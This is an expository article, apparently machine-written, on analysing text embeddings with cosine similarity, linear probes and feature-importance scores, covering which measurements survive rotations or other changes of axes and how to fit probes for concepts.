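# Linear Probes, Cosine Similarity and Feature Importance in the Analysis of Text Embeddings

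## Embeddings, concepts and the two ways of analysing them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text, which may be a single word, a word in context, or a whole document. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists, so a search engine can match a query to a page that shares no words with it, and a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative can handle words that were not in its training data. The lists contain from about fifty to several thousand numbers. Usually nobody decides in advance what each number should stand for, so people who want to know what an embedding contains have to work it out afterwards.

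Researchers have analysed embeddings in two ways. Some look for meaning in the geometry of the space, in its directions, angles and distances. Others rank the individual numbers in an embedding by how much each one helps a predictive model. An embedding with d numbers is a point in a space with d axes, where d is the dimension and each number is a coordinate.

### Dot product, length, cosine and direction

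The simplest embeddings can be built by counting. Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) turns that observation into vectors by counting how often each word in a corpus appears near each other word. Three rows and three columns of its Wikipedia counts are enough to do some geometry by hand.

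| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For "cherry" and "information" that is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so "cherry" has length √(442² + 8² + 2²), about 442.1, and "information" about 5,187.7. A raw dot product makes a poor measure of similarity because long vectors score high with almost everything, and frequent words have long count vectors. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

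cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 40,716 / (442.1 × 5,187.7), or 0.018, for "cherry" and "information", and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an embedding with a direction measures how far the embedding reaches along it. Take the direction (0, 0.707, 0.707), which ignores "pie" and weighs "data" and "computer" equally. "Cherry" reaches 7 along it, "digital" 2,371 and "information" 5,167. This is a crude direction for the concept of computing, and it is a mix of two columns. (A concept, here and below, is any property that varies from text to text and that somebody can label: topic, sentiment, grammatical number.)

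### Three kinds of learned embedding

Count vectors are unwieldy because they have an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Modern embeddings are much shorter, and training sets their values.

Static word vectors came first. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two methods known as word2vec. One predicts a word from the averaged vectors of its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Jurafsky and Martin explain a popular variant of skip-gram with the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam". The pair (apricot, jam) serves as a true example, and randomly drawn pairs such as (apricot, aardvark) serve as false ones. A small classifier computes the probability that a pair is true as 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w)), where w is the vector of the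 target word and c that of the candidate neighbour. Each training step moves the vector for "apricot" a little towards the one for "jam" and away from the one for "aardvark". After a pass through a large corpus, the classifier's weights are used as the embeddings.

GloVe, from Stanford, uses co-occurrence counts from the whole corpus instead of processing one window of text at a time. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) observed in *GloVe* that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the raw frequencies. In their corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water", which is related to both, had a ratio of 1.36. They fitted two vectors per word, one for its role as target and one as neighbour, so that the dot product of a target vector and a neighbour vector, plus a constant for each word,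 approximates the logarithm of the pair's count. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, differences between word vectors capture these ratios. Stanford NLP's *GloVe* page offers a new set of vectors, released in July 2025, with 50 to 300 coordinates.

A static method gives "mouse" one vector, whether the text is about rodents or computer accessories. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute vectors that depend on context. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Every layer of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the words on both sides of a token, while models built to generate text use only the words before it. In both cases,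 a token's embedding varies with the sentence and the layer, so "the embedding of *mouse*" is an incomplete description unless both are given. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about how a model represents a concept has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the data.

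To get one vector for a whole sentence, developers have to pool the token vectors. The Romanian embedding models in *Neurograf v1* (2026) average the final hidden states over all tokens. *GEM* (2026) describes a model that appends a special token to the text and takes the hidden state at that position. Pooled vectors still come from a model trained to predict words, so developers usually train the model further for similarity. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the dominant method, contrastive training, which starts from a pretrained language model, then pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart.

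The loss that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used is typical. For sentence i with embedding hᵢ and a partner with embedding hᵢ⁺, training minimises

−log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all partners in the current batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in cosine. The loss is small when a sentence is closer to its own partner than to anyone else's. Where do the partners come from? In the simplest version each sentence is its own partner. Gao and colleagues ran it through BERT twice with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, so that the two embeddings differed slightly. When they switched off the same part both times, the score on a standard similarity test fell from 82.5 to 43.6. A second version used pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, with contradictory sentences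 as extra negatives, and did better still.

The losses of word2vec, GloVe and SimCSE use embeddings only in dot products or cosines, which sum over all coordinates. No term in these losses ties a particular meaning to a particular coordinate, which matters when the space is rotated.

### Linear classifiers, trees and importance scores

A classifier is a rule, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns new cases to classes. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an embedding x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and classifies the embedding as positive if the total, w · x + b, is above zero. The weights form a vector w, and dividing w by its length gives a direction. The classifier therefore tests whether the embedding's component along that direction exceeds a threshold. A linear probe is such a classifier, or the corresponding regression for a numerical property, fitted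 to embeddings without changing the model that produced them.

A decision tree makes a prediction through a chain of tests, each on one column, such as whether the patient is over 50 and, if so, whether the disease has lasted more than ten years. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees grown on random samples of the data. Gradient-boosted trees are grown one after another, and *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. An ordinary tree can only approximate a slanted boundary between two classes with a staircase of single-column cuts, whereas a linear classifier can represent it with one weighted sum.

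A feature-importance score measures how much an input column contributes to a model's predictions. Forests have built-in scores, based on how well the splits on a column separate the classes. *Among Us* (2025), a study of conspiracy theorists' language on Reddit, warns that these scores can mislead when columns are correlated, and uses SHAP values instead, which divide a single prediction among the columns. Each column's average absolute SHAP value over many predictions then determines its global rank.

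### Which direction, or which columns?

Researchers in the geometric tradition look for the direction along which a concept varies. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), neuroscientists were training classifiers on recordings of brain activity in the early 2000s, well before anyone did so with language models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the linguistic version to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors. Lee and colleagues collect many examples of directions reported since then, including directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness. They also count the new papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", the claim that models represent concepts as directions, and find 11 in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

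Analysts in the other tradition want to know which columns matter most. This question comes from work on tables with named columns, such as age or income. The Reddit study had 110 columns of psycholinguistic measurements, each defined before the forest was fitted. When one of them ranks high, the reader learns something about how conspiracy theorists write.

An embedding has no such headings. Jurafsky and Martin say the coordinates of dense vectors "don't have a clear interpretation", and the difference is easy to see when named and unnamed columns are ranked together. *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026) trained forests on a medical dataset about relapses, using clinical variables alongside principal components of language-model embeddings. Principal components are the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, so each was already a mix of coordinates. With one language model,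 the first component ranked highest. With another, the second component ranked highest, and components filled 14 of the top 20 places. Age and disease duration also ranked high. A doctor can think about why age should matter. The top rank of "component 2" is good evidence that the embeddings helped the forest, but it doesn't show what information in the text was useful.

The same difficulty arises with raw coordinates. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, used a random forest to classify words from their embeddings, and a SHAP analysis found no coordinate that stood out. Even the strongest one moved predictions only between −0.10 and +0.06. The study concludes that predictive power is spread fairly evenly over the space. A concept that lies along a direction mixing many coordinates would produce this pattern, but the ranking can't establish that such a direction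 exists, because it scores each coordinate separately.

### Decodable, stored in a certain form, used

Whichever question an analyst starts from, the result can support three different claims about a property. The property is decodable if some procedure can recover it from the embedding. It is stored in a certain form if a specified kind of procedure, usually a linear one, can recover it. The model uses the property if the model's later computations depend on it.

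Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give examples from biology of information that is present but not easily usable, and of information that is usable but not used. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a linear classifier could read it. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, even though the rat is looking for food and has no use for it. They also compare hard-to-read information to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key, because whether information is usable always depends on the reader.

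Whether a linear probe can detect a property can depend on how the analyst describes it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the pieces on the same boards were relabelled as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth layer. The poor first result was therefore weak evidence about whether the model tracked the board.

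Use is the hardest of the three to establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. Some experiments support this worry. Belinkov describes a study in which researchers trained models on data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states, and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it caused a large drop in the model's performance. But a third team used a probe for grammatical number to adjust hidden states, which improved the model's predictions on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. So probes sometimes find information that a model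 uses, and the way to find out whether they have is to change that information and see how it affects later processing, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends.

Scoring decodable and used information separately takes less computation. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) defines decodable information as how much a linear probe on a hidden state improves next-token prediction over a baseline without access to that state. For used information, it replaces the probe with the model's own final matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores. This is closer to the model's actual behaviour than any probe, but at an early layer it misses information that later layers convert into a form the matrix can use.

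It also matters which system's use is being studied. A finished sentence embedding is its model's final output, so no later layer uses it. The systems that use it are downstream, such as a search engine that compares cosines or a classifier trained on the embeddings. Importance scores likewise describe only the model they were computed for. If coordinate 212 has a large SHAP value in a random forest trained on embeddings, the forest relies on that coordinate, but the score is no evidence about whether the language model does.

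## Which measurements survive a change of axes

Suppose a model multiplies an embedding h by a matrix of weights W to get its output scores. Now replace every embedding h by Ah, where A is any matrix that can be undone, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The new scores are

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh,

the same as before. The two versions agree on every possible text, so no amount of training data can determine which set of axes is the right one.

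Rotating the axes can change how much each coordinate contributes to a score without changing the score itself. For example, if h = (2, 1) and one output has the weights (1, 3), the score is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, and both coordinates raise it. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives h = (0.71, 2.12) and weights (−1.41, 2.83). The score is still 5, but the first coordinate now contributes −1 and the second 6. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves the same point for models that represent the categories in a table as embeddings, and advises analysts to interpret predictions and relationships rather than coordinate values.

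An invertible linear map multiplies vectors by a matrix A whose effect can be undone, and it can stretch the space and change angles. A rotation, which here includes reflections, multiplies vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity (Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped). Rotations keep all lengths and angles the same.

### Which maps a model allows

Static word vectors have the most freedom. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that dot-product objectives like those of word2vec and GloVe have no unique solution. Multiply every word vector ρ by A and every context vector α by A⁻ᵀ, the transposed inverse, and each dot product is unchanged:

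(Aρ) · (A⁻ᵀα) = ρᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀα = ρ · α

The stretched vectors fit the training objective equally well but have different cosines. To see how much this could matter, Carrington and colleagues took published word2vec vectors with 300 coordinates and stretched each axis by its own factor, choosing the factors to match human ratings of word similarity. On a test of 353 word pairs, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797. With 300 adjustable factors and 353 pairs, much of that gain must be overfitting, and they warn that such vectors may do worse on other tests. But the result shows that the score on a similarity test can change a lot without changing the value of the training objective.

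Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that a penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors rules out stretching the axes but still allows rotating them. Averaging over all equally plausible solutions gives zero for every word, because reversing the sign of every vector produces another equally plausible solution. They make the solution unique by fixing as many context vectors as there are coordinates. The resulting axes are a convention, because the analyst chooses which vectors to fix.

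As with word2vec, the vectors at a language model's output layer can change without changing its predictions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that next-token probabilities stay the same if the hidden states are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ and the token vectors they are compared with are multiplied by A, for any invertible matrix A. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a converse. If two models assign the same probabilities to every next token in every context, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, then an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states. The probabilities therefore don't determine the angles between vectors at this layer, but a concept that a linear probe can read in one model is also linearly readable in the other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) illustrates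 how to look for such a map by fitting a linear regression from one set of word embeddings to another.

Encoders trained on cosine similarity are more constrained. Rotating the embeddings leaves the SimCSE loss unchanged, but stretching them along one axis generally changes their cosines and therefore the loss. Training directly shapes the angles between embeddings in these models and leaves only the choice of axes undetermined.

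Rotations are also the maps that pass through a whole transformer, provided its normalisation treats all directions alike. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. A transformer block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear operation, and the model adds the result to x. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The first matrix undoes the rotation before σ and the second restores it afterwards, so the block returns QF(x). The addition then gives

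Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)).

Many models also apply RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. That number depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change it. (RMSNorm usually also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but the next weight matrix can absorb it.) The rotation carries through to the output matrix, which cancels it. A general stretch cannot be cancelled this way after RMSNorm, because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

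Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. This singles out the direction whose entries are all equal. Ashkboos and colleagues moved the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, so that any rotation is allowed. To shrink models, they then rotated the vectors between blocks onto their principal components and deleted the components with the least variation. With up to 25 percent of its parameters removed, Llama-2 70B kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for.

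The allowed maps can differ even within one transformer. Each attention head uses dot products between "query" and "key" vectors to determine how much weight each token gets. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in standard dot-product attention, applying any invertible map to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the dot products unchanged. The angle between two queries therefore has no fixed meaning, though the angle between two hidden states in the same model may have one. Position encodings in newer models restrict which maps can be used on the queries and keys, but still leave some choice.

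### What each method keeps

Analysts usually add a penalty to a probe's loss to keep its weights small. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and tends to push many weights to exactly zero. The table shows which results stay the same when the analyst transforms all embeddings and repeats the analysis.

| Result | Any invertible linear map | Rotation |
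|---|---|---|
| Predictions of an unpenalised linear probe | same | same |
| Predictions of an L2-penalised probe | changes | same |
| Cosine similarity | changes | same |
| Nearest neighbours | changes | same |
| Principal-component spectrum | changes | same |
| Predictions of an L1-penalised probe | changes | changes |
| Statistics of a single coordinate | changes | changes |
| Trees and forests that split on one coordinate at a time | changes | changes |

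Rotation does not change cosine similarity. For a rotation Q, (Qv) · (Qw) = vᵀQᵀQw = v · w, so dot products stay the same. Lengths do too, because a vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Each vector therefore keeps the same nearest neighbours, whether the analyst measures closeness by cosine or by distance.

For any weights w of an unpenalised probe on the original embeddings, the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same scores on the transformed embeddings, by the identity used above for word2vec. Each probe in one space therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same loss, and the best probes in the two spaces are counterparts. An L2 penalty preserves this match only if w and A⁻ᵀw have the same length for every w, which is true only if A is a rotation. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, gives the full proof for logistic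 regression, the most common kind of probe. Ng also requires the unpenalised probe to have a unique best fit, which matters in practice. With 768 coordinates and a few hundred texts, a probe can usually separate the classes perfectly, in which case larger weights always lower the loss and there is no best fit. The software's result then depends on its stopping rule or on a small penalty, and the first row of the table no longer applies.

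An L1 penalty also changes under rotation. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty rises to 1.41, although the predictions are identical. Rotation also affects decision trees, because a boundary that took one split becomes slanted, and the tree needs many splits to approximate it. Unlike cosine similarity, trees are unaffected by stretching individual axes, because their thresholds stretch by the same factor.

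The principal-component spectrum is the list of variances along the principal components, and analysts use it to judge how many directions account for most of the variation in a set of embeddings. A rotation changes the directions of the components but not their variances. Other invertible maps can change the variances, and whitening makes them all equal. In a small image classifier studied in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026), the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and all equalled 1 afterwards.

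Preprocessing can move a method from one row to another. Many analysts rescale each coordinate to unit variance before fitting a probe. Because that rescaling depends on the axes, an L2-penalised probe fitted afterwards no longer survives rotation. By contrast, whitened h and whitened Ah differ only by a rotation, so cosines and L2-penalised probes computed after whitening are the same under every invertible map. This invariance does not imply that whitened cosines match human judgement any better. Ng counts any learner that first converts its data to principal components as rotation-invariant, provided the coordinates are not rescaled beforehand. On that condition, the forests in the medical relapse study would have ranked "component 2" just as highly if the embeddings had been rotated first, though a stretch could still have changed the ranking.

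Dependence on the axes can be an advantage, so the bottom three rows aren't a list of bad methods. Ng proved that even when only one input matters, a rotation-invariant learner can need a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. With an L1 penalty, the number need grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input among up to 1,000, the L1-penalised classifier's error stayed low, while the L2-penalised classifier's approached that of random guessing. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains why. A rotation-invariant method does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't benefit when the answer lies along an axis. Choosing an L1 penalty or a tree means assuming that the answer does lie along an axis. That assumption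 is often reasonable for a table with columns for age and income, but it needs a justification for an embedding.

### Directions in the data and weights in a probe

A difference in means and a probe's weight vector are both lists of d numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine, but a change of axes affects them differently. A difference in means runs from one point in the space to another, so if every embedding h becomes Ah, the difference v becomes Av. The probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep its outputs the same. Similarly, when a shop switches from metres to centimetres, a two-metre cloth measures 200 and the price per unit falls to a hundredth, so the bill stays the same.

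If A is a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the difference between the class averages, v, and the probe's weight vector, w, rotate together and the angle between them stays the same. A stretch can change that angle. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Doubling the first axis and halving the second changes v to (2, 0.5) and w to (0.5, 2). Their dot product is still 2, so the probe separates the two class averages by the same margin as before, but the cosine between v and w falls to 2/4.25, or about 0.47.

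Yao and colleagues prove that no rule, apart from sending everything to zero, converts probe weights into displacements consistently under all invertible maps. The analyst therefore has to add an inner product, a fixed way of measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is a defensible choice between the blocks of a transformer with RMSNorm, because the architecture allows only rotations there. For word2vec vectors, or for hidden states seen only through the output layer, the choice needs separate justification. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses the "causal inner product", which amounts to picking a particular A that puts hidden states and token vectors into a shared space.

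An analyst might find a direction by difference in means, compare it with others by cosine and then report its length. Difference in means finds the corresponding direction after any invertible linear map, but cosine is preserved only under rotations and uniform scaling, and length only under rotations. Yao and colleagues conclude that the final claim is only as general as the most restrictive step, unless the steps' dependence on the axes happens to cancel out.

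### Angles and neighbours in trained models

Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. Every run begins with random vectors and ends in a random orientation, so the coordinates of "cat" in one run can't be meaningfully compared with those in another. But the cosine between "cat" and "dog" was similar in the first three runs, at 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782. Word2vec's loss permits stretches that change angles, so the cosine could have varied much more. Presumably the starting vectors and the update steps limit training to solutions that differ by little more than a rotation.

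To measure how stable a word's embedding is, researchers therefore compare quantities that rotation doesn't change, usually the word's list of nearest neighbours in each run. Rettenmeier describes one measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the length of each list, and another, the Jaccard overlap, that divides it by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten share eight words, the first measure is 0.8 and the second is 8/12, or 0.67.

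Some differences between training runs go beyond a rotation of the axes. Across 128 runs of fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, scores on a Finnish word-analogy test ranged from 38.6 to 47.4, compared with 73.7 to 74.8 in English. Rotation leaves these scores unchanged, so it can't explain the spread in the Finnish scores.

Cain tested the effect of stretching the space in two networks, a small one that classifies handwritten digits and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each, Cain multiplied the last hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by the matrix's inverse. The networks' predictions did not change.

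| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Jaccard overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.721 | 0.723 |
| Predictions unchanged | 100% | 100% |

Cain reads the overlap of 0.72 as meaning that 28 percent of neighbours changed, which is too high. Two lists of ten with a Jaccard overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 entries, so roughly one neighbour in six changed. Stronger stretching had larger effects. When the matrix stretched its most affected direction 20 times as much as its least affected one, the mean change in cosine on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and 37 percent of images got a new nearest neighbour.

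These are small image classifiers, not language models, and Cain transformed only one layer, followed only by a linear classifier. The result applies most directly to systems with the same structure, such as word2vec or a language model's output layer. It applies poorly to the inside of a transformer, where normalisation rules out most stretches. Cain also chose the matrices, so the experiment shows that a network with the same predictions could have had different cosines, but not how often training would produce one. The steady angle between "cat" and "dog" suggests that for word2vec it seldom does.

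Similarly, the symmetry argument shows that the individual coordinates of an embedding need not mean anything, but not that they never do. Suppose a trained model keeps sentiment in coordinate 212. A rotated copy would make the same predictions with sentiment spread over hundreds of coordinates, but the analyst is studying the unrotated model. Something other than the predictions would have had to put sentiment in that coordinate, such as an optimiser that favours certain axes. The argument also doesn't cover the vectors inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, where σ acts on each number separately and a rotation would change the result. Whether a particular model's axes carry meaning therefore has to be tested, and an analyst who has ranked its coordinates can start by rotating the embeddings at random and ranking the coordinates again.

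## Fitting a linear probe for a concept

An L2-penalised linear probe makes the same predictions whichever way the axes point, so an analyst can use one without knowing whether individual coordinates carry meaning. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. In one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 percent of validation images, and the error fell almost steadily to 31 percent in the deepest block. At about the same time, Adi and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings to predict properties such as sentence length, and in 2018 Conneau and colleagues did the same for tense and the depth of a sentence's parse tree. According to Belinkov,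 both groups were responding to how little anyone knew about what these embeddings captured.

### From labelled examples to an accuracy

The analyst defines a concept by labelling examples, and the probe finds whatever separates the labels in that collection. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, studied sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics, in which one message expressed pleasure and the other annoyance. Because the two messages share a topic, topic can't predict the label, but length still can. In one model's Yoruba embeddings, the most reproducible "sentiment" direction was at layer 2, where it had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction separating long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues therefore excluded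 any layer where this overlap reached 0.15.

The next choices are the layer and the token position. Analysts usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the best, which inflates the reported accuracy if they pick the layer using the test data. In a model where each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it, only the last token's embedding can draw on the whole sentence, so many studies use it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements in Llama-2 models, used the closing punctuation mark. Embeddings at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. The main alternative to using the last token is averaging over all tokens. In the sentiment study, last-token directions were more reproducible than averaged ones for every model in English and Hausa, but the Yoruba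 results were mixed.

The analyst then runs every text through the model once and saves the embeddings. Fitting changes only the probe's weights. If the model's weights could change too, the model might learn the concept during fitting, and high accuracy would not be evidence about the original model.

A random split into training and test texts is often not good enough. If "superb" appears on both sides, the probe can score well by memorising the embedding of that word, without learning anything about sentiment in general. Templates such as "The city of X is in Y" cause the same problem. The remedy is to keep each group of texts that share a word, template or topic on one side of the split. Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose the layer and fit the probe, and the other fifteen to test it. An analyst who first estimates a direction and then trains a classifier on it needs a third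 set, as in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026).

The last step is to fit the probe and report its accuracy with a confidence interval. For Yoruba, a probe on the smallest Gemma 4 model classified 62.5 percent of 120 test messages correctly. The binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 120) = 0.044 and a 95 percent interval of about 54 to 71 percent, but it assumes that the messages are independent, and the eight messages on each topic are not. Said and colleagues instead drew whole topics at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and recomputed the accuracy each time. They kept the fitted probe fixed, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from training on only 40 pairs.

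### Three ways to fit the direction

Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average embeddings of the positive and negative examples. The simplest probe uses the difference in means as its weights:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

It classifies an embedding h by whether w · h is above or below the midpoint of the two class averages, the rule in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference for the way embeddings vary within each class:

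w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their own class average. If the classes are equally common, the threshold is again the midpoint.

Logistic regression has no such formula. It models the probability of the positive class as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), and training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α|w|²

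where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the sum runs over the N examples, and α sets the strength of the L2 penalty. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) also fits a linear support vector machine, which differs from logistic regression only in its loss.

A small case shows why the directions differ. Imagine film reviews with two-coordinate embeddings. Positive reviews average (1, 0) and negative ones (−1, 0). Longer reviews have higher values on both coordinates, so that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

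Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [2.78, −2.22; −2.22, 2.78]

with a semicolon between rows. The difference in means is (2, 0), and LDA turns it into (5.56, −4.44), which points 39 degrees away. Take a short positive review at (−0.5, −1.5). The difference in means gives it a score of 2 × (−0.5) = −1 and misclassifies it. LDA gives it −2.78 + 6.66 = 3.88, which is correct, because the low second coordinate reveals that the review is short and the negative weight compensates. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference in means classifies 84 percent of reviews correctly and LDA 95 percent. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, yet it gets almost as much weight as the first, which should worry anyone who reads importance from weights.

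With unlimited data of this kind, unpenalised logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA, as *The Geometry of Truth* proves. The penalty changes that. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

2αw = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

When α is very large, the weights are close to zero and pᵢ is nearly the same for every example. The right-hand side is then approximately proportional to μ⁺ − μ⁻, so a strong penalty moves the logistic direction towards the difference in means. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, so analysts commonly add a constant to its diagonal. Increasing this constant also moves the LDA direction towards the difference in means.

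*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the difference in means, LDA and logistic regression on real embeddings, with 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 coordinates. It measures AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. LDA and logistic regression performed almost identically. LDA's median advantage over the difference in means was only 0.008, but on the 22 hardest cases the gap was 0.117. Three concepts (causation, authorisation and the severity of a threat) were easy for logistic regression and hard for the difference in means. Their class averages apparently differ along directions with a lot of other variation, as in the film reviews.

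A probe that classifies well may not have a reproducible direction. Said and colleagues repeatedly split their test topics in half, estimated a direction from each half and took the cosine between the two. The cosine was higher for the difference in means than for logistic weights in all 23 comparisons, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. But for the difference in means at the last token, the cosine was only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 in English. The 0.10 came from the same Gemma model whose probe classified 62.5 percent of Yoruba messages correctly, so two analysts with different Yoruba topics could both report a working probe and have nearly perpendicular directions.

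A logistic probe finds one set of directions that is sufficient for the task, but others may work equally well in the same data. Naowarat and colleagues looked for gender in BERT embeddings of short biographies, using logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to remove a concept from embeddings. A classifier using only the directions from either method did as well as one using the whole embedding. But a new classifier could still recover much of the gender information after they removed the logistic directions, and almost none after they removed the LEACE directions.

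Logistic regression is the usual choice for classifying new texts that resemble the training set, and LDA does about as well when there are enough examples to estimate Σ. The difference in means is better for estimating how the embedding moves when the concept changes. In the film example, sentiment moves reviews along the first coordinate only, but the LDA direction would also move them along the second. *The Geometry of Truth* makes this argument against logistic regression, and reports that differences in means were usually more effective at changing Llama-2's answers when added to its hidden states. The difference in means also has no settings to tune, which makes it a good baseline for the other two methods.

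### A probe for whole parse trees

The probes so far predict one label from one embedding. Syntax consists of relations between words, so Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for pairs of words. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, through "to", "went" and "chef". "Chef" is one link from "was" because the chef is the one who was out of food. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds the tree.

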